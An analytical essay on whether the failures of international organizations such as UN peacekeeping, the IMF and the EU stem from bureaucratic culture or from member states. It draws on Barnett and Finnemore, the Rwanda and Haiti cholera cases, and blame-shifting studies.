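# Bureaucratic Culture or Member States: Who Is to Blame When International Organizations Fail

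## Who acts when an international organization acts

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and join as members. The treaty sets out the organization's aims, and a permanent staff works for it from a headquarters. The United Nations (UN) covers the widest range of issues. The World Bank lends for development, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble, and dozens of smaller bodies do narrower jobs, such as helping national police forces work together.

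Many people have died when some of these organizations failed. "The UN" can refer to diplomats, officials, soldiers and the governments behind them, and scholars of international relations disagree about which deserve the blame when it fails. Some blame the staff, whose habits and shared beliefs can lead them away from the job they were hired to do. Others blame the member governments, which control the mandate, the money and the troops. A third group thinks the two causes usually work together.

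### Who did what at the UN in the 1990s

Most of the argument concerns UN peacekeeping in the 1990s, so it helps to know in some detail how that work was divided. An international organization's member states make decisions in its governing body, and its permanent staff, called the secretariat, prepare those decisions and carry them out.

The governing body for peacekeeping is the Security Council, a group of fifteen states. Ten of them hold seats for two years at a time. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the permanent five, always have seats, and any one of them can veto a decision. The Council decides whether to create a mission and writes its mandate, which sets out the mission's tasks and how far its soldiers may use force.

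Before the Council voted, UN Secretariat officials in New York, working under the Secretary-General, collected reports from the field, briefed the Council and recommended options, usually with an estimate of the troops each would need. After the vote, they looked for governments willing to send soldiers, turned the mandate into instructions and answered the mission's cables. A Council member with no embassy in the country concerned might know little beyond what these officials chose to pass on. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, who set out the culture explanation in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), count this control over information as one of the two main sources of a secretariat's power. The other is people's respect for impersonal rules and the officials who apply them.

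The Council and the Secretariat had no soldiers of their own, so they relied on governments to lend them battalions. Governments could refuse, attach conditions or bring their troops home. Member states also paid the bills, often late. The force commander, himself a general on loan, directed contingents that still answered in part to their own governments, and only those governments could court-martial their soldiers. The International Law Commission (2011), in its draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, notes that a state keeps disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over the troops it places at the UN's disposal.

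Suppose the Council orders a mission to protect a town. Officials ask for a certain number of troops, governments offer fewer, and the commander spreads them thinly. When an attack comes, headquarters advises restraint, the battalion's own defence ministry tells it to take no casualties, and the town falls. All of them contributed to the failure, and the more contributors there are, the harder it is to determine each one's share of the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

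### Failure, dysfunction and pathology

Failure here means that the organization did not achieve what it had publicly committed to do. An organization can fail in this sense even if no one in it acted badly, because some tasks are too hard and some opponents too strong.

Barnett and Finnemore define dysfunction as behaviour that undermines the organization's stated objectives, whatever its cause. They reserve the word "pathology" for dysfunction that an observer can trace to bureaucratic culture, meaning the rules, routines and shared beliefs through which staff interpret events and decide what is appropriate. If peacekeepers abandon a town because their government has recalled them, that is dysfunction but not pathology. It would be pathology if they left because officials had come to regard any use of force as a breach of neutrality. Calling an episode a pathology is therefore a claim about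 its cause and needs evidence.

These definitions use the organization's proclaimed mission as the standard. Barnett and Finnemore chose it because international organizations draw much of their authority from the claim that they are effective, so it matters whether the claim is true. They also concede that behaviour that wrecks the public mission may suit some members very well. A government can vote for a mandate to be seen doing something, without wanting the mandate fulfilled. The mission that follows is a failure by the terms of the resolution, but it may have given that government everything it wanted.

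Many economists and political scientists had assumed that states would close any international organization that did not serve them, so any that survived must be useful. Barnett and Finnemore reply that these organizations repeatedly produce self-defeating results and nobody shuts them down. They are right, but this does not by itself show that the staff are at fault. States may keep a failing organization alive because its failures do them little harm, or because it gives them somewhere to send problems they do not want to solve.

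### Four places to look for a cause

Barnett and Finnemore sort explanations of dysfunction by whether the cause lies inside or outside the organization, and by whether it is material (money, posts, troops, power) or cultural (beliefs, norms, ideas of what is proper). Combining these two distinctions gives four types of explanation.

| | Inside the organization | Outside the organization |
|---|---|---|
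| **Material** | Bureaucratic politics: departments compete for budgets, staff and turf | State interests: governments disagree, withhold resources or do not want the mandate fulfilled |
| **Cultural** | Bureaucratic culture: rules and shared beliefs lead staff away from the mission | World polity: the organization follows outside ideas of what is legitimate, whether or not they work |

Bureaucratic politics is the most familiar of the four from national government. The political scientist Graham Allison described government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. Two UN departments that both want to run a relief operation might settle on half the trucks each, and the food might then arrive late. Everyone involved may have known the better plan, but it would have required one department to give up its share.

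Money is the plainest example of how state interests constrain an organization. Cholera broke out in Haiti in 2010, and six years later Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon was still asking governments to pay for the response, which he estimated would cost about $400 million over two years. In remarks that the United Nations published on 1 December 2016, Ban called the lack of funds "a familiar obstacle". When governments withhold money, they leave officials with only bad options. The political scientist Robert Keohane told Barnett and Finnemore that organizations often pursue a policy because they are weak and have no autonomy, and that observers mistake this for independence.

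The world polity cell is named after a school of sociology that studies how ideas of legitimacy spread around the world. Barnett and Finnemore's example is arms export control. Many export control arrangements include a large number of states, although nobody has shown that this is the most efficient way to stop weapons from spreading. Governments favour these broad arrangements because multilateral action has come to seem legitimate.

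Some evidence for the role of bureaucratic culture comes from an observer of the World Bank, who found that its working-level staff kept collecting the data their procedures already produced and drew up development goals from those data, rather than first deciding what a country's development required and then gathering the data. This can happen without any department gaining a bigger budget or any government ordering it.

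The main dispute is between bureaucratic culture, which is internal and cultural, and state interests, which are external and material. These explanations sit diagonally across the table, so they differ on two points, which is easy to overlook when reading the case studies. Proof that officials in New York made the fatal decision would not establish the culture explanation, since those officials might have been protecting a budget. Proof that pressure came from outside would not show that governments were pursuing their interests either, because the pressure might have come from a widely shared idea of how peacekeepers ought to behave.

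Barnett and Finnemore accept that the causes of failure can overlap. They write that conflicting demands from states can produce missions and structures that are prone to pathology, which leaves room to argue that member states and bureaucratic culture cause failures together.

### What caused it, who is to blame, who is liable

Asking who is to blame for an outcome can mean asking what caused it, who is morally responsible for it, or who, if anyone, is legally liable. These questions can have different answers.

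The cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how much the answers can differ. Philip Alston reconstructed the events in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016), a report he wrote for the UN as an independent expert. Nepalese peacekeepers, who had finished their training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak there, began arriving at a camp in Haiti on 8 October 2010. About a week later, a sanitation company working for the mission emptied the camp's waste tanks. The pit meant for the waste was full, so the driver dumped the load, and much of it ran into a stream that feeds the Artibonite River. By May 2016 the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections.

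A panel of experts appointed by the Secretary-General reported in 2011 that the evidence "overwhelmingly" pointed to human contamination of the river with a South Asian strain. The panel added that the waste could not have caused such an epidemic without Haiti's poor water, sanitation and health care, and concluded that the outbreak was nobody's fault. Alston found this inconsistent. The panel may well be right about sanitation, since most disasters need several conditions at once, but that does not rule out the peacekeepers as a cause or settle whether anyone was at fault. In 2013 the panel's members named people associated with the camp as the most likely source, and explained that by "no fault" they had meant that nobody introduced cholera deliberately. That explanation leaves open whether someone was at fault through carelessness, for which people are routinely blamed.

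The UN eventually accepted "a moral responsibility to the victims" of the epidemic in its *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General on Haiti* (2016), dated 19 August. The statement opens by noting that, one day earlier, a United States appeals court had upheld the UN's immunity from a lawsuit over the epidemic. Jan Eliasson, the Deputy Secretary-General, told the news agency IPS that the UN could now accept moral responsibility and apologize because of the ruling.

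The UN continued to deny legal responsibility and refused to set up any procedure for hearing the victims' claims. Immunity determines whether a court may hear a case against an organization, not whether the organization broke a rule. Alston therefore argued that the UN could admit legal responsibility and offer a remedy while keeping its immunity. He also listed the wording that had helped officials avoid the subject for years. In their reports, they wrote that cholera had "emerged" or "occurred." When others asked about responsibility, officials spoke of "blame" instead, and then dismissed the "blame game" as unhelpful.

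Under the International Law Commission's articles, an organization commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The breach does not generally have to cause damage, and taking part in a catastrophe is not in itself a wrongful act. Attribution is harder when states lend soldiers to the UN. The soldiers' conduct counts as the UN's if the UN had "effective control" over that particular conduct, which a court has to establish from the facts. The Commission also accepts that the same act can be attributable to both a state and an organization, so finding one of them responsible does not clear the other.

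A failure to act can be lawful even when almost everyone condemns it. *Failures to Protect in International Law* (2015) points out that the law may permit, and sometimes even require, bystander states and organizations to do nothing.

An organization might cause harm without being capable of moral responsibility, as a flood does. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations* that a group can deserve blame if it has a way of making decisions that is distinct from its members' own, and if members can bring moral reasons into that process. She thinks that some international organizations, including parts of the UN, meet both conditions. Critics object that the Security Council merely adds up national interests and that the veto often stops it from acting. Collins replies that no single state, not even the United States, can be sure of getting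 the decision it wants. Her reply is less convincing when the Council fails to act, because any permanent member can block a decision to send troops, even though it cannot secure one alone. Many of the worst failures were failures to send troops.

Toni Erskine (2004), in *Blood on the UN's hands*, is more cautious. She would treat the UN as a moral agent only with qualifications, and she asks who should bear the burden when it cannot act. The UN's 1999 report on the Srebrenica massacre assigned part of the responsibility to "the international community as a whole". If Collins is right, that community cannot be blamed because it has no means of making decisions, although the particular governments and organs within it can be.

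Explaining officials' conduct by their organization's culture does not necessarily excuse it. In *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, a book on Rwanda, Barnett argues that the UN's culture reshaped the ethical commitments of well-meaning people, but that the UN still bears some moral responsibility for the genocide.

### Why reformers need the answer

Political scientists often describe states as principals, who delegate a task, and a secretariat as their agent, which carries it out. If an organization fails because the secretariat pursues its own ends, states should tighten control through narrower mandates, closer reporting and stricter budget oversight. If the states themselves caused the failure, tighter control would give them more power to repeat it, so they should let the organization choose its problems and methods with less interference.

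In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall argues that the main obstacle to good performance is states' habit of using international organizations for narrow national ends. He gives less weight to the fear of disobedient officials, which he calls the "rogue-agency" account.

The culture explanation gives only limited support to the case for tighter control. Officials with bad routines may be following their rules exactly, so a government that responds to their failure by adding rules could make the problem worse. Stricter supervision would help only if it made officials check whether the mission was succeeding.

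## The case against bureaucratic culture

The culture explanation began as a criticism of other theories. In the 1990s, most scholars of international organizations borrowed their ideas from the economics of the firm. Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson had asked why companies exist when people could in principle buy every service they need on the open market. Their answer was that markets are costly to use, because buyers lack information and contracts are hard to write, and companies avoid some of these costs by doing the work in-house. Political scientists applied the same reasoning to states, arguing that governments set up organizations to help them cooperate because they lack information about one another and fear being cheated.

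Realists, who think states mainly compete for power and security, expected international organizations to achieve little, while neoliberals, who think states can often gain from cooperation, expected more. Both schools treated an organization as a tool of its members. Barnett and Finnemore argue that this assumption steered research away from failure. Scholars who assumed that states create organizations because they are useful focused on why states create them, and had little reason to check what the staff did afterwards. Their theories gave them no grounds for expecting an organization to defeat its own purpose repeatedly, so they seldom looked for examples.

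The assumption suits companies better than it suits the UN. A company has a balance sheet, and competitors may drive it out of business if it performs badly. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that many other organizations are more like a political science department, with a vague mission, few clear signs of success and no serious threat of closure. Bad habits can last a long time in such organizations.

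Principal-agent analysis allows for staff who disobey, but the analyst has to know in advance what the staff want. This is fairly easy with a lawyer or a doctor, who would be in business without any particular client. It is harder with a secretariat, because states created it and wrote its mission statement. Many analysts assume that officials want bigger budgets and wider authority, an idea the economist William Niskanen developed for government agencies. Barnett and Finnemore doubt that this assumption is enough. In the 1990s, many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations. Barnett and Finnemore think scholars have to study the staff to find out what they want.

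### How rules give staff power and narrow their view

Barnett and Finnemore take their account of staff from the German sociologist Max Weber, who wanted to know why people obey. In older forms of rule they obeyed a person, such as a charismatic leader or a hereditary lord, but in a modern office they obey rules, and an official has authority only through the post. Weber called this rational-legal authority. An official who turns down an application can say "sorry, those are the rules", and the applicant will usually go away, even if angry.

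*Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) defines authority as an actor's ability to use institutional and discursive resources to make others defer to it. Most international relations theory reserves authority for states, because only states are sovereign. Barnett and Finnemore reply that people within a country also defer to experts, religious leaders and the heads of charities, none of whom are sovereign.

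International officials' authority depends on seeming to have no interests of their own. Part of peacekeepers' authority comes from the claim that they are neutral and only carry out Security Council resolutions, and Barnett and Finnemore note that UN officials put considerable effort into protecting that image. Neutrality is therefore valuable to the staff whether or not it helps a particular mission.

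The 1999 article and the 2004 book differ slightly on how much officials gain from controlling information. The article treats this control as a main source of their power. In the book, Barnett and Finnemore concede that powerful states with an interest in a subject usually know more about it than the secretariat does. They instead emphasize interpretation, through which officials help decide whether there is a problem at all, what kind it is and whose job it is to solve it. This affects how far the staff can be at fault, because officials who hold back facts can mislead only governments without sources of their own, but even a well-informed government may accept a misleading description of a conflict.

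The UN's refugee agency, the UNHCR, influences who gets protection through its legal and working definition of a refugee. According to Barnett and Finnemore, the category also encouraged the agency's officials to see refugees as powerless by definition, and to think that nobody therefore had to consult them about sending them home.

The features that make a bureaucracy competent can also narrow its staff's view. Routines let a large office respond predictably to familiar requests, but staff who follow them may stop considering the purpose of the response. Specialization helps people master one part of a job but can make them lose sight of the rest. Professional training also instills its own values, as when doctors learn to put life first and economists learn to prize efficiency.

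Barnett and Finnemore blame culture because they think it shapes the goals that officials value, so an official can act rationally by the standards of the office and still work against the mission. This goes further than saying that officials are short of time or information. They add that culture can also produce good behaviour, and that only research can show whether it has helped or harmed in a given case.

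### Five ways in which culture can defeat a mission

Weber warned that rules could become ends in themselves, which Barnett and Finnemore call the irrationality of rationalization. The UN presumably wants countries coming out of war to have peaceful, stable and just governments, and elections are one means to that end. But officials came to treat an election as the sign that an operation had succeeded, so they held elections even where the evidence suggested it was too early, as UN and government officials frequently admitted. In Bosnia, the voting ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

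Bureaucratic universalism is the habit of applying one template everywhere. The UN envoy Yasushi Akashi had some success in Cambodia by avoiding force and any appearance of taking sides, and then became the Secretary-General's Special Representative in the former Yugoslavia. Critics cited by Barnett and Finnemore argue that he kept the same commitments there, did not see how different Bosnia was, and failed to use force to defend the safe havens when it would probably have worked.

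The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a gradual process, the normalization of deviance, when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People bend a rule once, after careful thought, because the risk seems small. They do it again, and eventually the exception becomes the normal procedure. Staff who arrive later may not know that anyone worried about it.

The UNHCR may have gone through something similar. Before 1980 it saw repatriation as one of three lasting solutions for refugees, alongside asylum in a third country and integration in the host country, and it insisted that any return be safe and voluntary. Many commentators say it then relaxed this standard step by step and began to weigh refugees' protection against goals such as peace building, and that involuntary returns became more frequent. Barnett and Finnemore say they knew of no study of normalized deviance in an international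 organization, so this example is only suggestive.

Some organizations get very little feedback on their results, which Barnett and Finnemore call insulation. After intervening in Somalia, the UN set up conferences to learn lessons from the mission. Jarat Chopra, a scholar of peacekeeping, observed that their structure kept out any information that would blemish the UN's record. The anthropologist James Ferguson found a different kind of insulation at the World Bank. The Bank described Lesotho as having precisely the problems it knew how to solve, and its description had little in common with the country that historians and geographers knew.

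Finally, a large organization may contain cultures that clash, which Barnett and Finnemore call cultural contestation. In Bosnia, the UN's relief agencies felt bound to help people in need, while many others in the organization put impartiality first. Security Council resolutions authorized "all necessary means" to deliver aid and protect civilians, but the UN avoided taking sides because it feared losing its neutrality and future effectiveness. Its policies ended up contradicting one another. Shashi Tharoor, a UN official closely involved in the decisions, said it was "extremely difficult to make war and peace with the same people" in the same place at the same time.

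This differs from bureaucratic politics because the two camps would have disagreed even with unlimited money. But the staff are not clearly to blame. The Council had called in its resolutions for force from a mission that also had to maintain working relations with every side, and Barnett and Finnemore accept that clashes inside an organization often begin with contradictions outside it.

They expect any bureaucracy to suffer to a limited degree from rules that become ends, universal templates and normalized deviance, since these follow from what a bureaucracy is. Three conditions can make them worse, and can also create insulation and internal clashes:

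- **A vague mission.** Departments can each read their own purpose into it.
- **Weak feedback.** Staff do not find out that a routine has failed, or nothing happens to them when it does.
- **Strong professionalism.** People with the same training come to share a view of the world that outsiders do not hold.

UN peacekeeping clearly met the first two conditions. The effect of professional training is less clear. Some observers reversed Barnett and Finnemore's account of rules and habits, arguing that soldiers trained for wars between states carried that mindset into civil conflicts and behaved too aggressively. Akashi's critics blamed the UN's habits for too little force. Both could be right, because soldiers and diplomats bring different habits to a mission, but the theory does not predict which habits will prevail.

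### How peacekeeping principles became values

*Rules for the World* applies the argument to the International Monetary Fund, the UNHCR and the UN Secretariat. Barnett and Finnemore argue that economic expertise at the Fund made ever deeper intervention in national economies seem logical, even to states that had barred it in the Fund's founding articles. In a review of the book, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2006) writes that the case studies trace such mission creep to bureaucratic cultures rather than to the demands of states. In the chapter on peacekeeping, however, Barnett and Finnemore criticize officials for doing too little.

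Peacekeeping took shape during the Cold War, mostly as lightly armed soldiers standing between two national armies that had agreed to stop fighting. It rested on three principles: the consent of the parties, impartiality between them and the minimum use of force. *Peacekeeper Impartiality*, a study of how the second principle works in practice, calls them the "holy trinity" of peacekeeping. The principles suited that setting because soldiers too weak to win a battle need both sides to accept them, and a side will withdraw its consent if the peacekeepers start shooting or if it thinks they favour the enemy.

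UN peacekeeping grew very quickly after the Cold War. Barnett counts thirteen operations between 1945 and 1988 and another thirteen in the next three years. The number of peacekeepers rose from 9,700 in 1978 to more than 73,000 in 1994. Many of the new missions went to civil wars, where there might be no front line and one party might be killing civilians. The mood in New York was nevertheless triumphant. Kofi Annan, then under-secretary-general for peacekeeping, remembered everyone being excited by what the organization could now do.

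Barnett and Finnemore argue that as peacekeeping became bureaucratic, it developed a culture in which its principles were worth defending for their own sake. Many officials believed that the UN's moral standing, authority and powers of persuasion depended on impartiality, and that taking sides in one country could damage the UN's work in others.

An official who thinks this way can reason sensibly to a terrible conclusion. Using force without the parties' consent means taking sides, which could ruin the UN's ability to help elsewhere. Restraint therefore seems responsible, even while people are dying. Barnett and Finnemore say an "institutional ideology of impartiality" made it legitimate to ignore crimes against humanity in Rwanda.

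The UN has since changed what it means by impartiality, which suggests that the interpretation common in the early 1990s was not the only possible one. Emily Paddon (2013), in *Taking Sides*, finds that the dominant conception has shifted since 2000, making peacekeeping more coercive. Claims to impartial authority no longer depend solely on terms that every party accepts. But *Peacekeeper Impartiality* connects the shift to the growing prominence of civil wars and to expectations that peacekeepers will protect civilians. If that is right, outside pressure could change the culture, and governments that wanted a different kind of peacekeeping might have got it sooner.

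### Barnett's moral argument about Rwanda

Michael Barnett joined the US Mission to the UN in 1993 as a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. He worked on peacekeeping there and covered Rwanda for much of the genocide. The Carnegie Council's *A Problem from Hell*, the record of a 2002 discussion, describes him as someone who saw the American reaction at first hand. He therefore witnessed a member state's conduct directly but the Secretariat's only indirectly. For *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he also used archives and interviews with many of the participants to reconstruct the UN's role.

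Barnett's moral argument starts from what the UN knew. He writes that in the weeks before the genocide, the organization was increasingly aware, or had good reason to suspect, that crimes against humanity were taking place in Rwanda. Its own force commander had cabled a warning that January. Barnett argues that officials made reasoned choices and took moral considerations into account, and he rejects the explanations that they were incompetent or cynical. Many people in New York believed that they were "doing the right thing" when they did not act.

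In Barnett's view, the UN's culture had stopped these people from recognizing a duty to aid at the outset of the genocide. This diagnosis is more worrying than cynicism because an organization can replace cynics with better people, but if well-meaning staff reach such a decision by following its values, their replacements may well decide the same way. It also explains why he assigns some moral responsibility to the UN itself, beyond any that individuals bear. Barnett ends the book by asking whether anyone can build moral institutions.

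The phrase "many in New York" is ambiguous, because government diplomats worked there as well as UN staff. If the diplomats sincerely shared the peacekeeping culture, it was not peculiar to the Secretariat. If they did not, they may have found its principles a convenient reason to send nobody. Barnett gives some support to the second possibility when he writes that the UN of the early 1990s suited states that wanted to do "something but not too much", and cites the former UN official Brian Urquhart's description of the organization as a useful dumping ground.

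The review essay *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002) covers his book and accounts by Bruce Jones and Linda Melvern. It judges that the three make a fairly convincing case for the UN's responsibility. It also finds in them a "devastating indictment" of leaders and citizens in the most powerful states, above all the United States, for failing to create the conditions the UN needed to fulfill its mandate.

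### The limits of the claim, and the charge against its rivals

Barnett and Finnemore argue that the nature of bureaucracy makes certain kinds of self-defeating behaviour possible or even likely, but not inevitable. Particular conditions determine whether it happens. They compare their work to learning the structure of DNA, which makes it possible to explain a genetic disease but does not by itself predict who will fall ill.

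They also accept that state demands can help create an organization's culture and can override it. The five mechanisms interact, and outside pressure shapes all of them. These concessions make the theory more believable but also harder to disprove, because its defenders can use outside influence to explain cases that do not fit.

Barnett and Finnemore think the state-centred theories have a worse problem. A realist could say that the norms and categories that international organizations promote are mostly the ones that strong states favour, so the organizations' apparent power is really the power of those states. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this may be true, but insist that scholars test it against other possibilities. Scholars cannot do this with a theory that assumes organizations have no purposes of their own, because such a theory gives them no reason to look for autonomy and no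 way to recognize it.

A fair test would need cases in which officials and strong states wanted different things, and a record of who prevailed. Barnett and Finnemore say that research on the European Union, where scholars had challenged the state-centred view most directly, had not clearly supported that view. They also cite studies of human rights, weapons taboos and environmental practices in which international organizations and campaign groups successfully promoted policies that strong states did not at first support.

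These examples are good evidence that organizations can act independently of powerful governments. It is harder to show that they did so when a peacekeeping mission failed, because an official who recommends restraint may believe in it or may expect governments to refuse anything more.

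## The case against member states

If officials recommend restraint because they expect governments to refuse anything more, those governments have shaped the decision even if they said nothing. The state-centred explanation builds on this point by claiming that governments decide which options a secretariat has, and that when all of those options are poor, the outcome will be poor whoever works there. This explanation can hold even if officials are unwise and governments do not control every detail.

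Barnett and Finnemore describe this position fairly, although they argue for a different one. On this view, they write, states often leave officials to choose "between the bad and the awful". Officials face the same poor choice whether governments are deadlocked or want the organization to fail. But governments are less to blame when they are deadlocked, because each may have wanted some kind of success.

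Keohane's warning against mistaking weakness for independence applies to such choices. A secretariat that does something its members never publicly asked for may be doing the only thing they will pay for. A peacekeeping department that sends a small, neutral force into a massacre may be independent and misguided, or it may have asked for a large force that nobody would supply.

### Withholding money, troops and authority

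A government can vote for a mission and then weaken it by paying late. In July 2025, UN peacekeeping was nearly $2 billion short, more than a third of its budget, according to figures from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, in *UN's global peacekeeping missions face sharp decline amid funding crisis*. Several missions cut personnel because governments had delayed or withheld their contributions. SIPRI counted 78,633 international personnel in peace operations at the end of 2025, 17 percent fewer than a year earlier and 49 percent fewer than in 2016.

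Unpaid dues also give a government influence it could not win in a vote. In May 2026, Eugene Chen wrote in The Global Observatory about documents in which the Trump administration said it aimed to pay "a significant portion" of what the United States owed for that year's regular UN budget, but attached conditions.

International organizations can be short of troops as well as money. General Henry Anyidoho, the Ghanaian deputy commander of the UN force in Rwanda, said he would never understand why it received so few troops. The journalist Linda Melvern describes the part Western governments played in her book on the genocide, *A People Betrayed*. One UN employee wrote to her that the organization keeps receiving new mandates without the means to carry them out, "and then gets blamed for failure".

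Governments withhold authority from international organizations when they cannot agree on a policy. When Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked rebels and civilians in Libya in 2011, the European Union (EU) imposed economic sanctions and sent humanitarian aid, but its members did not agree on anything stronger (Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2024, *No place to hide*). EU officials therefore had no joint intervention to run, however capable they were.

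### Weak by design

Some organizations are weak from the start. The political scientist Terry Moe explained how this happens to American government agencies, and called the process the politics of structural choice. A new agency is usually a compromise between groups that want it to work and groups that do not want it. Opponents who cannot stop the law creating it can still bargain over its structure, and they ask for a small budget, slow procedures and many chances to appeal its decisions.

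An agency's supporters do some of the damage themselves. They know that their opponents may win a later election and take over the agency, so they restrict it with detailed rules that a hostile leader could not easily change. Those rules also limit a friendly leader, so the agency is worse at its job than the one its supporters would have built alone.

Opponents have even more leverage in international negotiations. A company cannot opt out of a national law, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty, and an organization may be of little use without the most reluctant states. The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN in 1945. Governments also gave the postwar trade system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, no enforcement powers. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes it as an informal negotiating forum. Governments replaced it in 1995 with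 the World Trade Organization, which has a formal system of litigation. They had therefore chosen the earlier weakness and could remove it when they wanted to.

Moe's argument works best when governments themselves negotiated an organization's treaty. Barnett and Finnemore cite research from the 1990s finding that existing international organizations, rather than states, were creating most of the new ones. Officials helped design those new organizations, so states may not deserve all the blame for the flaws.

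### Overriding the rules when the stakes are high

A well-designed organization can still fail if its most powerful member ignores the rules. Stone set out to explain how the United States can control the IMF with only 17 percent of the votes.

His explanation starts with outside options, meaning what a state could achieve alone or through another forum. A state with good outside options cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on a matter it cares about intensely, because everyone knows it could go elsewhere. The other members want to keep it in the organization, so they tolerate informal procedures that let it have its way in such cases. In return, it participates and lets the organization follow the formal rules in ordinary times.

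This arrangement has limits, because each time the leading state abuses its privilege, the organization loses legitimacy with other states and becomes less useful to the leading state too. Stone thinks the IMF has tilted so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. But an organization that resists the leading state risks being bypassed. The United States sidelined the Security Council when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

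Member states sit on the IMF's Executive Board, which Stone describes as weak, and delegate a great deal to a strong management. Stone argues that this arrangement preserves a back channel through which the United States can control the Fund, since a weak board is in no position to object, although most observers would take it as a sign that the staff are independent. A secretariat's formal powers therefore don't reliably show who makes its decisions.

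To test the theory, Stone used the IMF's records of its loan conditions, which show whether borrowers met each condition and whether the Fund waived it. If he is right, American influence should produce exceptions to the rules only when the borrower is important to the United States and urgently needs money. Evidence that unimportant borrowers received the same exceptions would count against the theory. He illustrated the argument with financial crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina.

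However, a waiver does not prove American pressure. *Perfect Scapegoats?* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim 2024) cites research showing that the Fund tends to overlook broken conditions when a large borrower's crisis could spread to other countries. Staff economists might well choose leniency in such a case without any pressure from the United States. To distinguish fear of contagion from American pressure, a researcher would need to compare borrowers that pose a similar danger to the financial system but differ in their importance to the United States.

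### Why officials with bad options can look pathological

Suppose a UN official has to protect four towns but believes governments will send only enough soldiers to protect one. Asking for the full number might mean getting no mission at all, so the official accepts a small force, tells it to depend on the consent of the warring parties, and writes a memo on the importance of impartiality. Ten years later, a researcher finds the memo in the archive. Nobody recorded the conversations in which diplomats said no more troops were available, so the official appears to have cared more about neutrality than about the towns.

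Officials have good reasons to write such memos. They depend on governments for money and troops, and citing a principle is more tactful than complaining that members are unwilling to help. If the shortage lasts for years, the compromise may become a routine that newcomers learn and come to believe in. The researcher would then find a real culture of restraint, which governments had done much to create.

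This defence of officials can go too far. An official who expects governments to refuse a request might be wrong, and won't find out unless someone asks. Governments can fairly object to being blamed for refusing a request they never received.

### Using the organization to absorb blame

Governments can also benefit from an organization's failure by blaming it in public. "Everyone blamed the UN", Melvern writes of Rwanda. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, blamed it for how little she knew about events, and Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said the UN was responsible. But Joyce Leader, the second most senior diplomat at the US embassy in Rwanda, later recalled that the embassy had "a very good sense" of what was happening on the first morning. She said it was clear that Tutsi were being systematically killed.

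Governments that host UN missions also use the UN as a scapegoat. Polity's *UN peacekeeping in Africa needs tighter parameters* (2022) describes politicians in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic doing this to draw attention away from their own failures. According to Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl's *Multi-level Blame Games*, politicians generally prefer to blame someone at a different level of government from their own.

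Zangl and colleagues thought that whether the public blames member states or the international organization would depend on the kind of failure. Many scholars had assumed that states could always shift blame to the organization, because the public cannot follow its complicated decisions. When an organization fails to act, other governments and journalists can usually identify the state that blocked it. A state that fails to comply with an agreed policy is also easy to identify. But when the organization adopts a policy that works badly, many actors have shaped it, and people tend to blame the organization.

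They tested this on four EU failures, using eight quality newspapers from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Austria. A keyword search found 1,614 articles. The 397 relevant ones contained 574 statements in which an identifiable person or group blamed a named target for a failure.

| EU failure | Type | Statements | Blamed individual states | Blamed the EU or its members collectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
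| No joint intervention in Libya | Failure to act | 100 | 57% | 43% |
| Sanctions on Russia after 2014 | Failure to perform | 197 | 31% | 69% |
| Emissions trading scheme | Failure to perform | 147 | 14% | 86% |
| National climate plans | Failure to comply | 130 | 53% | 47% |

The pattern fits their expectation, although individual states received only a narrow majority of the blame over Libya and the climate plans, and the differences were not statistically significant in the British newspapers. Besides the EU's staff, the last column includes the bodies in which governments decide, so these figures cannot show how often the press blamed officials for something governments had done.

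Who gets blamed for a peacekeeping failure can depend on whether the UN failed to act or acted and performed poorly. A government that blocks a mission risks public blame for inaction. If it votes for the mission and then sends no troops, the public sees a UN policy that did not work, and the UN is likely to take more of the blame. Voting for a hopeless mandate can therefore be safer for a government than voting against it.

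But governments blame organizations less often than this reasoning might suggest. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in seven countries that took large IMF loans between 1997 and 2023, and found 824 statements about the IMF. Most were neutral, and the rest defended the IMF more often than they blamed it. Blaming the IMF may frighten investors and put a borrower's next loan at risk. Leaders whose own government had signed the loan agreement blamed the IMF in 8 percent of their statements, compared with 26 percent for leaders whose government had not.

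Scapegoating also seems to work poorly. In *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (2024), Abouharb, Brown and colleagues asked 1,946 Kenyans to read invented newspaper articles about unpopular economic reforms. People who read that the IMF had required the reforms blamed the Fund more, but in a separate rating they blamed President William Ruto as much as other readers did. Their support for him rose by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. This gain shrank by almost half, and was no longer statistically significant, when the article also quoted the opposition blaming the government.

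When the Kenyans had to choose between Ruto and the IMF, however, fewer of those who had read about the IMF's role blamed Ruto. *Populism and Voter Attitudes Toward International Organizations* (Kaya, Handlin and Günaydin 2020) distinguishes how much people blame the IMF in absolute terms from how much they blame it relative to their own government. Reading about the IMF's role shifted relative blame toward the IMF but did not absolve Ruto.

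In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) used a survey experiment in Pakistan to test two strategies: blaming the IMF openly, and keeping quiet in the hope that others would attract the blame. Neither strategy shifted responsibility to the Fund.

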